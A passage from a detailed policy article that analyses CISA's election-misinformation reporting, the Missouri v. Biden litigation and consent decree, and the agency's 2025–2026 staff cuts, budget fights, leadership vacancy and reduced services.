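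The timing fits that accusation, but it also fits other explanations. The Disinformation Governance Board had just collapsed, and any sensible official would have wanted to stop doing this work. The Center for Internet Security had also been collecting officials' complaints and sending them to platforms since at least 2020, so it was not a new front. Even so, if CISA kept paying for the service after deciding not to run it, the critics were right that the government had not really withdrawn.

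InfluenceWatch notes that most of the flagged links came from right-of-centre sources. The Election Integrity Partnership acknowledged that its tickets reflected the priorities of the people who filed them, such as their greater attention to swing states. But an unbiased search in November 2020 would probably also have found more false claims of fraud from the losing candidate's supporters than from the winner's. Distinguishing between these explanations would require more than the totals; it would require comparing how often analysts reported equally false posts from each side.

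### The case that companies could refuse

CISA's defenders argue that the platforms felt free to refuse, because they left 65 percent of the reported links alone even though analysts had selected posts that seemed to break the platforms' own rules. This is good evidence that the platforms used their judgement. It is weaker evidence that they felt free to refuse CISA, because most of the requests came from researchers, and a company might find a university easier to ignore than DHS.

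CISA also had no means of punishing the platforms, and it said in its emails that they were free to do nothing. The platforms had their own reasons to act, since advertisers and many users disliked false claims about voting, and the platforms' own rules prohibited such claims. They would have removed some of the reported posts anyway, though nobody knows how many.

About a fifth of the partnership's tickets concerned false information on how to vote, and few people would call reporting that censorship. People who believe a post with the wrong election date may miss their chance to vote. The county clerk is the best person to correct the date, and she would be failing in her job if she saw the post and told nobody.

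The dates fit poorly with the claim that this was a Biden administration project. CISA did its switchboarding in 2018 and 2020, when Trump was president and his appointee, Krebs, ran the agency, and it stopped under Biden.

### Where persuasion becomes coercion

The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. Facebook may delete a post for almost any reason, but an official may not order or threaten it into deleting lawful speech. Officials may still argue with the company, criticise it and ask it to remove posts. Bomboy (2024), in *The Supreme Court rules on the government pressuring websites to moderate content*, described the difficulty as deciding when alerting a website to supposed misinformation becomes unconstitutional.

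Under the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*, an agency can violate the First Amendment even if it has no power to punish. A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young people. It could not ban a book or punish a seller, but its notices mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions, and police officers visited afterwards to ask what the distributor had done. The Court held that this was censorship.

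In May 2024, the Court returned to the subject in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*. The NRA alleged that New York's insurance regulator had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if the insurer stopped doing business with the NRA. The Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described unconstitutional coercion. To identify coercion, lower courts often consider an official's tone, whether the official has regulatory power, whether the message mentions bad consequences and whether the recipient understood it as a threat, but no single factor is decisive.

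CISA does fairly well on this test. Its tone was neutral, it had no power over platforms, and it mentioned consequences only to disclaim them. How the platforms understood its messages is less certain, partly because CISA dealt with the platforms alongside the FBI.

The government can also be liable when no official has made a threat. If officials encourage a company so heavily that its decision is really theirs, a court can treat that decision as the government's own. Judges call this "significant encouragement", which is a much vaguer standard than coercion. The rulings on CISA relied largely on it.

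### Missouri v. Biden

Missouri and Louisiana sued the Biden administration in May 2022. They were joined by five people who said that platforms had restricted their posts, including three doctors and the publisher of a news website. Most of the case concerned COVID-19 and pressure from the White House, and CISA was one of many defendants.

| Date | Court | What happened to CISA |
|---|---|---|
| 4 July 2023 | Federal district court, Louisiana | The judge barred it from many contacts with platforms |
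| 8 September 2023 | Fifth Circuit appeals court | The court released it from the injunction |
| 3 October 2023 | Fifth Circuit, after rehearing | The court put it back under a narrower injunction |
| 20 October 2023 | Supreme Court | The justices suspended the injunction |
| 26 June 2024 | Supreme Court | The justices ruled that the plaintiffs had no standing |
| March 2026 | Federal district court, Louisiana | The parties settled with a consent decree |

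Judge Terry Doughty granted the first injunction on July 4. He wrote that, if the allegations were true, the case arguably involved "the most massive attack against free speech in United States' history". He barred officials from urging platforms to remove protected speech and from working with the Election Integrity Partnership for that purpose. He still allowed them to report crimes, security threats and posts that misled voters about how to vote. CISA could therefore have forwarded the clerk's complaint about voting by text message, but not one about a vague claim of fraud.

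The Fifth Circuit threw out most of Doughty's restrictions that September but agreed that the White House, the Surgeon General's office, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the FBI had probably broken the law. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Murthy v. Missouri* says the court largely upheld the injunction, while Techdirt's *5th Circuit Cleans Up District Court’s Silly Jawboning Ruling* (2023) welcomed the cuts. Both descriptions are fair, since the court kept the central finding against the main defendants but narrowed what they had to stop doing.

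The September ruling left CISA out because the judges found too little evidence that it had threatened platforms, openly or otherwise, and concluded that it had tried to persuade them instead. The plaintiffs asked the court to reconsider, and on 3 October the same three judges decided that CISA had probably gone too far.

The judges gave two main reasons. CISA's officials had sometimes told platforms whether a reported claim was true, so the judges thought the platforms had not decided independently how to handle it. CISA had also worked closely with the FBI to get platforms to change their rules on hacked and leaked material.

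The first reason is weak. An election office that confirms a polling station is open gives the platform a fact, but the platform still has to decide what to do about a post that says otherwise. On the court's reasoning, CISA would have been safer passing on complaints without checking them. The second reason is more serious, because a rule change affects everyone who posts on a subject, and the FBI does have power to investigate. But the evidence for it concerned meetings about policy and did not show that routinely forwarding complaints was coercive.

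### What the Supreme Court decided

The case reached the Supreme Court as *Murthy v. Missouri*, named after the Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy. SCOTUSblog's *Murthy v. Missouri* reports the Court's holding that neither the two states nor the five individuals had standing to seek an injunction. The vote was 6 to 3, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote the opinion.

Standing is the requirement that people who sue have a real stake in the outcome. To get an injunction, the plaintiffs had to show that they were likely to be harmed again soon, that a particular agency would be responsible and that a court order would help. If Facebook had removed one of their posts in 2020, for example, they would have needed evidence that CISA had caused the removal and was likely to cause another.

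Barrett found no "concrete link" between the restrictions and the officials' conduct (Howe, 2024, *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation*). The platforms had begun restricting some of the same kinds of posts before the officials contacted them. CISA had also stopped switchboarding in mid-2022, and the government said it would not resume for the 2024 election. Because an injunction prevents future harm, even clear proof of what CISA did in 2020 might not have been enough for the plaintiffs to win one.

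The three dissenters would have decided the free speech question. According to National Review (2024), they concluded that at least one plaintiff was entitled to win. Justice Samuel Alito, who wrote for them, focused on White House pressure on Facebook over COVID-19. His argument is hard to apply to CISA, which lacked the White House's influence and did not routinely send angry follow-up messages.

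Some of the administration's supporters overstated what the ruling established. *A Biden Administration Supreme Court Victory*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, said that Barrett had punctured a conspiracy theory about collusion between liberals and platforms. She wrote that platforms "had independent incentives to moderate content and often exercised their own judgment", which undermines the claim that officials were making the decisions. But "often" leaves room for cases in which platforms did not exercise their own judgment, and a ruling that these plaintiffs could not sue does not establish that officials behaved lawfully.

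### How the case ended

The case went back to Doughty's court, but Trump returned to office before Doughty could decide it. On his first day, Trump signed an order accusing the Biden administration of censorship, as Missouri and Louisiana had in their lawsuit. His Justice Department now represented the agencies the states were suing, and in March 2026 it agreed to a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce.

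The decree bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA from threatening social media companies with punishment unless they remove or suppress protected speech. The agencies also may not "unilaterally direct or veto" the companies' content decisions, according to the text quoted in the Louisiana Attorney General's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!*. Particle News' *Federal consent decree bars three agencies from coercing major platforms* reported that the decree lasts ten years and covers only the individual plaintiffs' accounts and official posts by Missouri and Louisiana officials, on five named platforms.

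The settlement, which CISA's opponents celebrated, also leaves the agency a good deal of freedom. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* explains that agencies may still give companies information that the companies "are free to use as they wish". Agencies may also say publicly that a post is wrong, as long as they don't attach a threat. On their face, these terms probably allow CISA to resume the practice that made it notorious, switchboarding with a disclaimer.

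Senator Eric Schmitt, who had brought the lawsuit as Missouri's attorney general, claimed a bigger victory. The headline of his *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026) says the settlement "concludes" that the government censored Americans. But the government admitted no wrongdoing, according to Particle News, and no judge made such a finding after a trial. A settlement between two sides that already agreed is poor evidence of what happened in 2020. Louisiana's attorney general, Liz Murrill, credited the decree with ending "Biden-era coercion tactics", although CISA's switchboarding took place under Trump.

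In July 2026, Masnick (2026) reported in *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* that a separate lawsuit against the researchers had been dismissed. Masnick, who has criticised these lawsuits for years, argued that the suit had already achieved actual censorship. He has a point, since researchers also have a right to study false claims and tell a company about them, and years of litigation make that expensive. The concern that an email from CISA could frighten a platform also applies to the effect of subpoenas and lawsuits on a university.

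### A defence in law and not in politics

The record shows that CISA helped bring lawful speech by Americans to the attention of companies that could suppress it, and that the companies sometimes did, but not that CISA forced them to. Whether this counts as censorship depends partly on how the word is defined. The evidence against CISA is thin if censorship requires compulsion, but some of the switchboarding qualifies if censorship includes any official effort to have lawful political speech taken down. Even then, a complaint about a false election date is much easier to defend than one about an exaggerated story of fraud.

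No court has finally decided how far the government may go in encouraging platforms to remove posts when it makes no threat. The Fifth Circuit reached two different conclusions about CISA less than four weeks apart, on the same evidence, and the Supreme Court's ruling left neither in force. The outcome of another case might depend on what platform employees thought when they received CISA's emails, and the public record contains little about that.

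CISA should probably have forwarded only reports of false information about how to vote, and published a list of everything it forwarded. Election officials would have kept the most useful part of the service, and the people whose posts they complained about could have seen what had happened. Secrecy hurt CISA badly, because each document that emerged through a lawsuit or a congressional inquiry looked like something it had been hiding.

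CISA's lack of power over the platforms was one of its best arguments in court, but it did little to help the agency politically. Voters who believed that the government had silenced them did not care whether it had used an order or a request. The White House cited censorship as a reason to cut CISA's budget almost three years after the agency had stopped switchboarding.

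## How was CISA cut in 2025 and 2026?

CISA lost about a third of its employees before Congress cut its budget. The administration did this mostly by persuading people to resign, but also by dismissing new recruits and moving staff to immigration work, none of which needed a vote in Congress. Congress's first cut to the agency's budget became law on 30 April 2026, and it was little more than half the size of the cut President Trump had requested.

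### How many people left

The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) tracks both the people CISA employs and the jobs in its budget.

| Date | People in post | Funded positions |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | 2,102 | 2,675 |
| September 2022 | 2,671 | 3,345 |
| September 2024 | 3,395 | 3,732 |
| September 2025 | 3,178 | 3,732 |
| March 2026 | 2,285 | No final figure |
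| 2027 request | Not applicable | 2,865 |

In September 2024, CISA had 337 more funded positions (jobs it has money to fill) than employees. By March 2026, it had lost 1,110 employees, or 33 percent of its workforce. The White House's budget for 2027 would remove 867 funded positions. This would not by itself require dismissals, because CISA would still have 580 more funded positions than it had employees in March 2026.

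CISA's official staff count fell by only 217 in the year to September 2025, then by 893 in the next six months. Yet by late May 2025 the press had reported that about 1,000 people were leaving. The terms of the resignation offers probably explain most of the difference. An employee who accepted in April could stop work within weeks but be paid until 30 September, and so was still counted all summer. DHS's plan for the October 2025 government shutdown listed about 2,540 CISA staff, some 640 below the September payroll figure. Officials and reporters later gave a figure of about 2,400, which fits a date between that plan and the March 2026 count.

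CISA's staff grew by 62 percent in the four years to September 2024, and the cuts then took it back below its size at the end of the 2021 fiscal year. A new administration could reasonably ask what the growth had achieved, though Congress had also given CISA more to do in those years, including the incident-reporting system it ordered in 2022.

DHS as a whole stayed about the same size, with 227,566 civilian employees in September 2024 and 227,846 in March 2026. Over the same period, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, grew from 20,606 to 30,102 employees, gaining more than eight for each one that CISA lost. The administration was changing what the department did, and general cost-cutting does not explain CISA's losses.

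### How the administration did it

| Method | When | Who could use it | Did Congress have to agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid administrative leave | From February 2025 | CISA and DHS managers | No |
| Dismissing probationary staff | February 2025 | DHS | No, though a court briefly reversed it |
| Resignation offers | January and April 2025 | The government's personnel office, then DHS | No |
| Ending contracts | From early 2025 | CISA and DHS | No, within the limits of spending law |
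| Transfers to other DHS work | Autumn 2025 | DHS | No |
| Layoff notices | October 2025 | DHS | No, but Congress cancelled them |
| A smaller budget | April 2026 | Congress and the president | Yes |

The cuts began in February 2025, when CISA put staff who had worked on elections and false information on administrative leave with full pay while it reviewed their work. The leave saved no money and affected fewer than 20 people in the first round, but it stopped the work immediately and showed everyone else at the agency which subjects had become dangerous to work on.

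On 14 February DHS dismissed about 130 CISA employees who were still on probation, the trial period that follows a federal appointment or sometimes a promotion. Probationary staff have few rights of appeal, and managers can dismiss them quickly for poor performance. Several states sued, arguing that the government was in fact carrying out mass layoffs without the notice the law requires. On 13 March a federal judge in Maryland ordered 18 agencies, including DHS, to reinstate the probationary staff they had dismissed. CISA did so but immediately put them on paid leave. An appeals court suspended the order on 9 April, which left agencies free to dismiss the same people again, and later ruled that the states had no standing to sue. Even if none of the 130 returned to work, they would account for only about an eighth of CISA's losses.

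Resignation offers reduced CISA's staff much more. In January 2025 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets personnel policy for the federal government, invited almost all civilian employees to resign in return for pay until the end of September. DHS made its own offer in April and added early retirement and lump-sum payments for some staff. This method was fast, and it was hard to challenge in court because people who accept an offer have little to complain about. But the employer does not choose who leaves. A malware specialist with a job offer from a bank can resign more easily than a colleague with no other job lined up, so CISA risked first losing the people it would find hardest to replace.

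Employees were deciding whether to accept the offers after seeing colleagues lose their jobs, and while managers were warning of more cuts. Calling all of these departures voluntary is legally correct but slightly understates the pressure on staff. Johnson (2026), in *Dems call CISA nominee ‘disqualified’ after nomination hearing*, overstates the dismissals by referring to "thousands of firings" over two years, since the net loss was about 1,100 people, most of whom seem to have resigned.

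CISA also lost contractors. In early 2025 it ended agreements with outside specialists who tested networks by attacking them, saying it was removing duplication. That June Kristi Noem, then the Secretary of Homeland Security, began requiring her personal approval for any DHS contract or grant above $100,000. That threshold is low for an agency that buys much of its software and expertise from companies. The staff figures exclude contractors, so CISA's working capacity may have fallen by more than a third. The administration can choose its contractors, but a 1974 law generally forbids it from withholding money that Congress has approved for a purpose.

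In the autumn DHS began reassigning CISA employees to ICE, Customs and Border Protection and the Federal Protective Service. Some faced dismissal if they refused, even when the new job was in another city. DHS has not published the number of employees reassigned. Transfers leave the department's headcount unchanged but reduce CISA's as much as resignations would.

### The layoffs that Congress reversed

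Much of the federal government closed for 43 days from 1 October 2025, when its funding expired. Before the closure, the White House budget office had told agencies to consider permanent layoffs in programmes that did not match the president's priorities. This was new, because shutdowns normally bring furloughs, in which staff stay home and are paid afterwards.

DHS sent layoff notices on 10 October, during the government shutdown. The government first told a court there were 176 notices and later lowered the figure. A department spokesperson said the layoffs were at CISA and would return it to its mission after years of censorship and "electioneering". Within days, a federal judge in California blocked many of the government's shutdown layoffs in a case that unions had brought. The law that reopened the government on 12 November cancelled the notices agencies had issued since 1 October and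 barred new ones until 30 January 2026.

These layoffs were the administration's most openly aggressive method of cutting staff and among the least productive. They required formal notices, which employees could challenge and Congress could cancel, but Congress could not cancel a resignation that an employee had signed six months earlier.

### Two and a half months without a budget

DHS's funding ran out again in 2026. According to *Homeland Security Appropriations*, by the budget writer fedbudgetguy, its stopgap money ran out on 13 February and the shutdown ended on 30 April. The parties disagreed over immigration enforcement, and the law that reopened DHS left out annual funding for ICE and the Border Patrol, which they still had not agreed on.

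CISA had little to do with that quarrel but suffered from it. It planned to keep fewer than 900 of its roughly 2,340 employees working, mainly on tasks that protect life and property. The Coast Guard's civilian employees, also part of DHS, went unpaid from 14 February until early April, according to the Congressional Research Service. ICE, by contrast, could draw on nearly $75 billion from a separate spending law that Congress passed in July 2025. That law gave extra money to seven parts of DHS, but not to CISA.

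Nobody knows how many people left CISA because of the funding lapses. The Congressional Research Service listed four possible causes of a fall in the Coast Guard's civilian staff, without choosing between them: job cuts, encouraged departures, stopgap budgets that disrupt hiring, and the lapses. All four applied to CISA too. Missing several paychecks in six months gives employees a strong reason to take jobs elsewhere and applicants an equally strong reason not to join.

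### What Trump asked for and what Congress gave

The 2026 federal fiscal year runs from October 2025 to September 2026. The president proposes a budget for each agency, and Congress decides on the appropriation, the sum the agency actually receives. In March 2025 Congress extended the previous year's funding, largely unchanged, for the rest of the 2025 fiscal year (Congressional Research Service, *Understanding the FY2026 DHS Budget Request*, 2025). CISA therefore still had its full budget when most of the resignations took place.

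| CISA's annual budget | Amount | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, enacted | $2,873 million | None |
| 2026, requested | $2,378 million | Down $495 million (17%) |
| 2026, enacted | $2,605 million | Down $268 million (9%) |
| 2027, requested | $2,487 million | Down $386 million (13%) |

In its first outline of the 2026 budget, released in May 2025, the White House proposed cutting CISA by $491 million. MeriTalk reported in June 2025 that House Republicans' homeland security appropriators had approved a cut of 4.6 percent, or about $130 million, roughly a quarter of what the president had asked for.

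Congress settled on a cut about twice as large as the House committee's. *Homeland Security*, a summary of the bill by House Appropriations Committee Democrats, says CISA would still receive $227 million more than the president had requested. Congress set aside $20 million of the total for hiring for critical positions. Trump did not sign the bill until only five months of the fiscal year remained. CISA had spent two and a half of the previous seven months in a shutdown that began in February, after an earlier shutdown in the autumn.

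### Why the 2027 cut has three sizes

The White House published its 2027 budget request on 3 April 2026, during the lapse and 27 days before Congress settled the 2026 budget. CyberScoop's *Trump budget proposal would cut hundreds of millions more from CISA* (2026) found a $707 million cut in the budget summary and a $361 million cut in another budget document. DHS and CISA did not immediately explain the difference. CISA's more detailed budget document put the cut at $386 million, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

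The last of these is the easiest to check because it is the difference between the 2027 request of $2,487 million and the 2025 budget of $2,873 million. The Congressional Research Service arrived at the same number. The size of the cut depends heavily on which budget the request is compared with. The request is $118 million below the budget that Congress passed at the end of April, but $109 million above what the White House had wanted for 2026.

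The $361 million figure almost certainly covers only CISA's operating account, which pays for salaries and day-to-day work. Subtracting $420 million for equipment and construction and $44 million for research from the 2027 request leaves about $2,023 million for operations. That is $360 million less than the roughly $2,383 million in the same account in 2025. This would also explain why CyberScoop found slightly more than $2 billion for CISA in the budget's appendix when the full request was nearly $2.5 billion.

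The White House probably reached the $707 million figure by adding up everything it wanted to remove and leaving out what it wanted to add. CyberScoop suggested that the two documents might have used different starting points, but a $707 million cut that ended at $2,487 million would have to start at almost $3.2 billion, over $300 million more than CISA had in 2025.

The additions include $66 million for a programme that monitors federal networks, $44 million for research on weapons of mass destruction that would move to CISA from another DHS office, and $41 million for pay, retirement and technical adjustments. Two smaller items bring the total to about $163 million. The request also creates 198 new posts, which would add another $40 million if each cost $200,000 a year. Together these sums would account for nearly two thirds of the gap between $707 million and $386 million. The rest may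 lie in items the published accounts don't describe, so additions probably explain the gap, but this is not proven. Either way, $386 million is the better measure of how much less CISA would have to spend than it did in 2025.

Part of the proposed cut had also happened already. CISA wanted to abolish 301 posts that layoffs and resignations had left empty, having concluded that none was "mission-critical". It also proposed to remove 223 posts from the lapsed chemical inspection programme. Removing those posts is sensible because the inspectors no longer have authority to inspect, and critics who count them as a new loss overstate their case. Abolishing posts that people left under pressure is different, because it makes temporary vacancies permanent.

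### The deadline of 11 December

Congress has not yet decided the 2027 budget. House Republicans proposed $31 million to fill critical positions at CISA and said they would move $100 million from earlier appropriations to support its core work, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases FY27 Homeland Security Appropriations Bill*. The full committee kept the $100 million when it approved the bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not publish its own homeland security bill until 12 November, six weeks into fiscal year 2027.

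The government is running on a stopgap law, formally called a continuing resolution, that expires on 11 December 2026. There was no agreement at the end of November, and Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, expected another stopgap. The White House has reportedly suggested one that lasts until 31 March, while some Democrats would prefer one ending in February. "Everybody's talking about a continuing resolution," said Mike Rounds, a Republican senator on the appropriations committee.

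A stopgap funding bill would generally keep agencies at existing funding levels, so CISA would avoid the president's proposed cut for a few more months. If Congress passes nothing, federal agencies will face their third funding lapse of the year. Managers are slow to make job offers because they don't know what their budgets will be in April.

### Nearly two years without a confirmed director

Easterly left on 20 January 2025, and the Senate has not confirmed a successor. Bridget Bean, a senior CISA official, ran the agency at first. Madhu Gottumukkala, who had managed technology for South Dakota's government under Governor Noem, became deputy director and then acting director that spring. Nick Andersen replaced him in February 2026 and is still acting director.

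In March 2025, Trump had nominated Sean Plankey, who had worked on cybersecurity at the Energy Department and the White House. A Senate committee approved him that July, but the full Senate never voted. Individual senators can delay a nomination by placing a "hold", a warning that they will object if the leadership tries to move quickly. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, placed a hold because he wanted CISA to publish a 2022 report on weaknesses in American telephone networks. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, placed one over a Coast Guard contract with a shipbuilder in his state. Neither complaint had much to do with Plankey's ability to run CISA. Trump nominated him again in January 2026, but he withdrew later that year after months without being confirmed.

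The vacancy probably made the cuts harder to resist, but it did not cause them, since DHS and the White House could have made them under a confirmed director. An acting director has most of the office's powers but can be replaced overnight, and cannot point to a Senate vote when arguing with the Secretary over money or staff.

Trump's next choice, Michael LoSapio, was the chief information security officer of Palantir, a data company that works extensively with the US military. His hearing on 19 November 2026 lasted less than an hour, and senators questioned him alongside nominees for other agencies. Geller (2026), in *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*, found that he said little about how he would run CISA. LoSapio promised to find the gaps that the cuts had left and report back to the committee. He would not say that CISA needed more money, telling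 Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, "I don't necessarily believe more money means more security." Matishak (2026), in *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses while denying Jan. 6 Capitol attack*, reported that he added he would ask for more if his analysis showed a need.

LoSapio could have said whether he thought 2,300 people were enough, since the staff and budget figures were public, although it is fair for an outsider to want to examine an agency's finances first. He was less cautious when Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, asked what would happen if Democrats did not fund the agency. He called that "catastrophic" and compared it to dialling 911 and getting no answer. Johnson noted that CISA would continue to operate during a shutdown, although past ones had hindered its work.

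LoSapio's answers about the 2020 election may matter more to his chances of confirmation than anything he said about security. He declined to say who had won and denied that the Capitol was attacked on 6 January 2021. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told him that he had disqualified himself. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*, reported that Wyden and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, both planned to delay his nomination. Democrats take control of the Senate in January, so he has only a few weeks to win over the current one, and CISA may well begin a third year without a confirmed director.

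### The reasons the administration gave

The White House wrote in its 2026 and 2027 budgets that it was returning CISA to its "core mission" of defending federal networks and making infrastructure more secure, while "eliminating weaponization and waste". The wording was identical in the two years, as CyberScoop noticed, and in the 2027 budget the White House promised to close offices that CISA had already closed. Officials also argued that CISA duplicated the work of other bodies and that states should handle matters such as school safety.

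The charge of censorship explains very little of the $386 million cut. Bennie Thompson of Mississippi, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said that as of 2023 CISA was spending $2 million on countering information operations, which is about half of 1 percent of the cut. The election security team that the 2027 budget request would abolish had 14 people. If the administration had wanted only to end this work, it could have done so without cutting the rest of the agency. The charge makes more sense as a reason for distrusting CISA as a whole.

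The "core mission" argument is better. An agency with a limited budget has to set priorities, and only CISA can do the job of defending federal networks. The request for more network-monitoring equipment fits that aim. But the White House also wanted to cut $15 million from the part of CISA that hunts for intruders and manages software flaws, and to remove 71 of the field advisers who help local governments and utilities. Neither kind of work seems to be a distraction from protecting infrastructure. The resignation offers fit the argument even less well, because they went to people both inside and outside the core mission.

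The best evidence that CISA wasted money is an audit of its retention bonuses, which were meant to keep people with scarce technical skills from leaving for better-paid private jobs. In September 2025 the DHS inspector general reported that CISA had spent more than $138 million on the bonuses from 2020 to 2024 and had managed them badly. Auditors found that 240 recipients had jobs that did not qualify, that about $1.4 million in back pay was improper, and that CISA had not kept proper records of who was receiving the money.

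CISA's own managers were responsible for these serious failings, but the failings don't justify a smaller agency. The bonuses were worth up to about $25,000 a year each, so the 240 wrongly chosen recipients cost at most about $6 million a year. The audit also appeared months after most of the employees who took the resignation offers had accepted them, too late to have been the reason for those departures. CISA has since proposed taking $18 million out of its pay-incentive fund and reserving the bonuses for critical jobs that need unusual qualifications, which fits the problem better than shrinking the agency.

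The administration's 2027 budget would also cut 85 posts, a tenth of the total, from the inspector general's office that had uncovered the bonus scandal. The office warned that this would reduce its capacity to deal with fraud, waste and abuse.

### Congress objects, and CISA starts hiring again

Democrats have been the louder critics. Thompson called the 2027 proposal "reckless" at a time of tension with Iran and China, and Slotkin used LoSapio's hearing to ask about the damage from two years of cuts. Republicans mostly expressed their doubts through the budget. House Republican appropriators provided for CISA's core work in both years, and in 2026 they openly rejected most of the president's cut. They were slower to defend its staff. A committee can vote money for a job, but the administration can leave the job empty unless the law also sets a minimum staffing level.

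CISA's leaders came to accept that they had lost too many people. In November 2025, weeks after DHS sent out layoff notices, Gottumukkala told staff in a memo that about 40 percent of positions in key mission areas were vacant and that this was hampering the agency. Official figures imply a similar vacancy rate for CISA as a whole, since 2,285 people in 3,732 positions would leave 39 percent empty. The 2027 request included 137 new "critical positions", and by the autumn of 2026 CISA was preparing to hire roughly 250 to 300 people.

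Hiring 300 people would be a modest recovery. If nobody else left, CISA would have about 2,585 employees, still some 800 fewer than in September 2024 and 280 fewer than even the president's budget allows for. The $20 million that Congress set aside in April would pay for about 100 recruits for a year, at $200,000 each including benefits, and CISA would have to pay the rest from its ordinary budget. It would also have a smaller bonus fund for recruiting. Johnson reported that the nominee to lead CISA would not commit to hiring more staff.

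## What was lost when CISA shrank?

CISA kept up most of the work that a small team can do for everyone at once. In 2026 it added more flaws to its public catalogue than in 2025, and it warned water utilities within days of the July attacks. It cut back on the help its employees give to individual hospitals, waterworks and counties, and it gave up most of its election work. Hiring could repair those losses, but it is less likely to win back the election officials who stopped telling CISA about their weaknesses because they feared the administration would use the information against them.

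| Service | What happened | The government's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Money for the election information centre | Ended in early 2025 | It no longer fitted the department's priorities |
| Six kinds of free assessment for operators | Ended in August 2026 | They were redundant |
| CyberSentry network sensors | 75% cut proposed for 2027 | Better technology costs less |
| Training money for outside partners | $45 million cut proposed for 2027 | Partners can use other free resources |
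| Election security team | Abolition proposed for 2027 | CISA should focus on its core mission |

### Less help for operators

In late August 2026, CISA stopped offering six kinds of free cybersecurity assessment that its regional staff had carried out for infrastructure operators. McKay (2026), in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*, reported that CISA called the services redundant, and that it was short of staff and money at the time. Both could be true, since a short-staffed agency has good reason to drop overlapping checks. Operators that can get the same check from another CISA team have lost little, but those that would have to hire a consultant may go without.

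Small water utilities are among the most likely to go without help. James Lewis, formerly of CSIS and now at the Center for European Policy Analysis, told McKay that many have about a dozen employees, one of whom handles cybersecurity in his spare time. Two years earlier, Lewis had met a large state's association of water utilities and found it "helpless back then". CISA was near its largest size then, so the cuts reduced support that had never reached many of these utilities.

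Lewis also said that if there is a point at which CISA stops functioning, "We've reached it." That goes too far, since CISA still issues directives and publishes warnings, but it may match the experience of an operator waiting for a requested visit. Industry leaders and local officials told one senator that they had seen "reduced responsiveness and support" from CISA, according to Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*. These complaints don't include counts of visits, so they don't show how far the service fell.

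CISA also lost David Stern, whom Greig called the driving force behind its early warning calls to ransomware victims. The service depends on tips from security researchers, who are more likely to call someone they know, and a successor will need time to earn their trust. Stern's departure doesn't prove that the calls became fewer or slower, but CISA's call records could show whether they did.

Operators could lose more if Congress accepts the president's 2027 budget, which would cut spending on CyberSentry. Under this programme, sensors monitor the networks of operators that volunteer and can detect intruders who are already inside, which CISA's ordinary scans can't. CISA called CyberSentry "a key capability" and said that improved technology would let it spend 75 percent less, Cybersecurity Dive reported. That is possible if the equipment has become much cheaper. The number of operators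 with working sensors would show whether CISA had saved money or merely reduced the service.

CISA was more open about its penetration tests, in which its staff try to break into an operator's systems. It predicted in the budget document that it would run up to 240 fewer tests, a reduction of about 60 percent, which implies a fall from roughly 400 tests a year to 160. If the whole $19.3 million cut came from testing, the government would save about $80,000 per lost test. A village water utility is unlikely to spend that much on a replacement.

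The administration also plans to expand some services. The budget would fund 53 more cybersecurity coordinators to work with states and territories, which would numerically offset most of the loss of 71 field advisers. But 50 of the coordinators would be junior assistants to the existing state liaisons, and may not be able to do what an experienced adviser does at a power station. The team that supports CISA's own eight sectors would get $6.6 million more. Markwayne Mullin, who succeeded Noem as Secretary of Homeland Security, has said that his department has a plan to rebuild CISA over the next year. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council told McKay that the administration's position was "deeply confused", because it was announcing recruits while asking Congress for deeper cuts.

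### From a free information centre to a paid one

On 3 March 2025, CISA emailed state election officials that it had stopped funding their free information centre because the centre "no longer supports Department priorities", according to Votebeat (2025), an election administration news site. That autumn, CISA ended its remaining support for the sister centre that serves state and local governments generally.

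The non-profit that runs both centres folded the election service into a larger paid membership, The Spokesman-Review reported in November 2025. Paul Lux, who chairs the election centre, expected the change to hurt small and poor jurisdictions most, because large ones can employ their own security specialists. Some states and counties also began paying for private services to prepare for the next election.

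The government saved little by ending the free service. *US cybersecurity agency releases election infrastructure plan 40 days before midterms* (Swenson, 2026) put the first cut at $10 million across two cybersecurity initiatives, only one of which was for elections. Even if the whole sum had gone to elections, it would have come to less than $1,000 for each of the country's roughly 10,300 election offices. An office that buys monitoring and advice on its own can't share the cost with thousands of others.

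DHS could fairly argue that the counties that benefit should pay, but members also supply many of the warnings. When a small county leaves to avoid the fee, it stops receiving alerts and the remaining members stop receiving its reports. Attackers who want to test a method unnoticed have reason to start with offices that have no specialist and no connection to the centre.

Election offices lost other help besides the centre. In 2023 and 2024, CISA carried out over 700 cybersecurity and over 1,300 physical security assessments for local election jurisdictions, according to the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute that campaigns on voting rights. In *Day Late and a Dollar Short* (2026), the Arizona Secretary of State's office complains that the state lost dedicated election security staff and coordinated assessments from early 2025. Secretary of State Adrian Fontes, the state's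 elected chief election officer, wrote to federal officials on 7 March 2025 to ask what help would remain.

CISA also stopped giving regular intelligence briefings and cut technical and financial support, several state officials said in NOTUS's *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled*. Contractors can scan an election office's network, but they can't supply federal intelligence about a foreign attack.

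### The 2026 midterms

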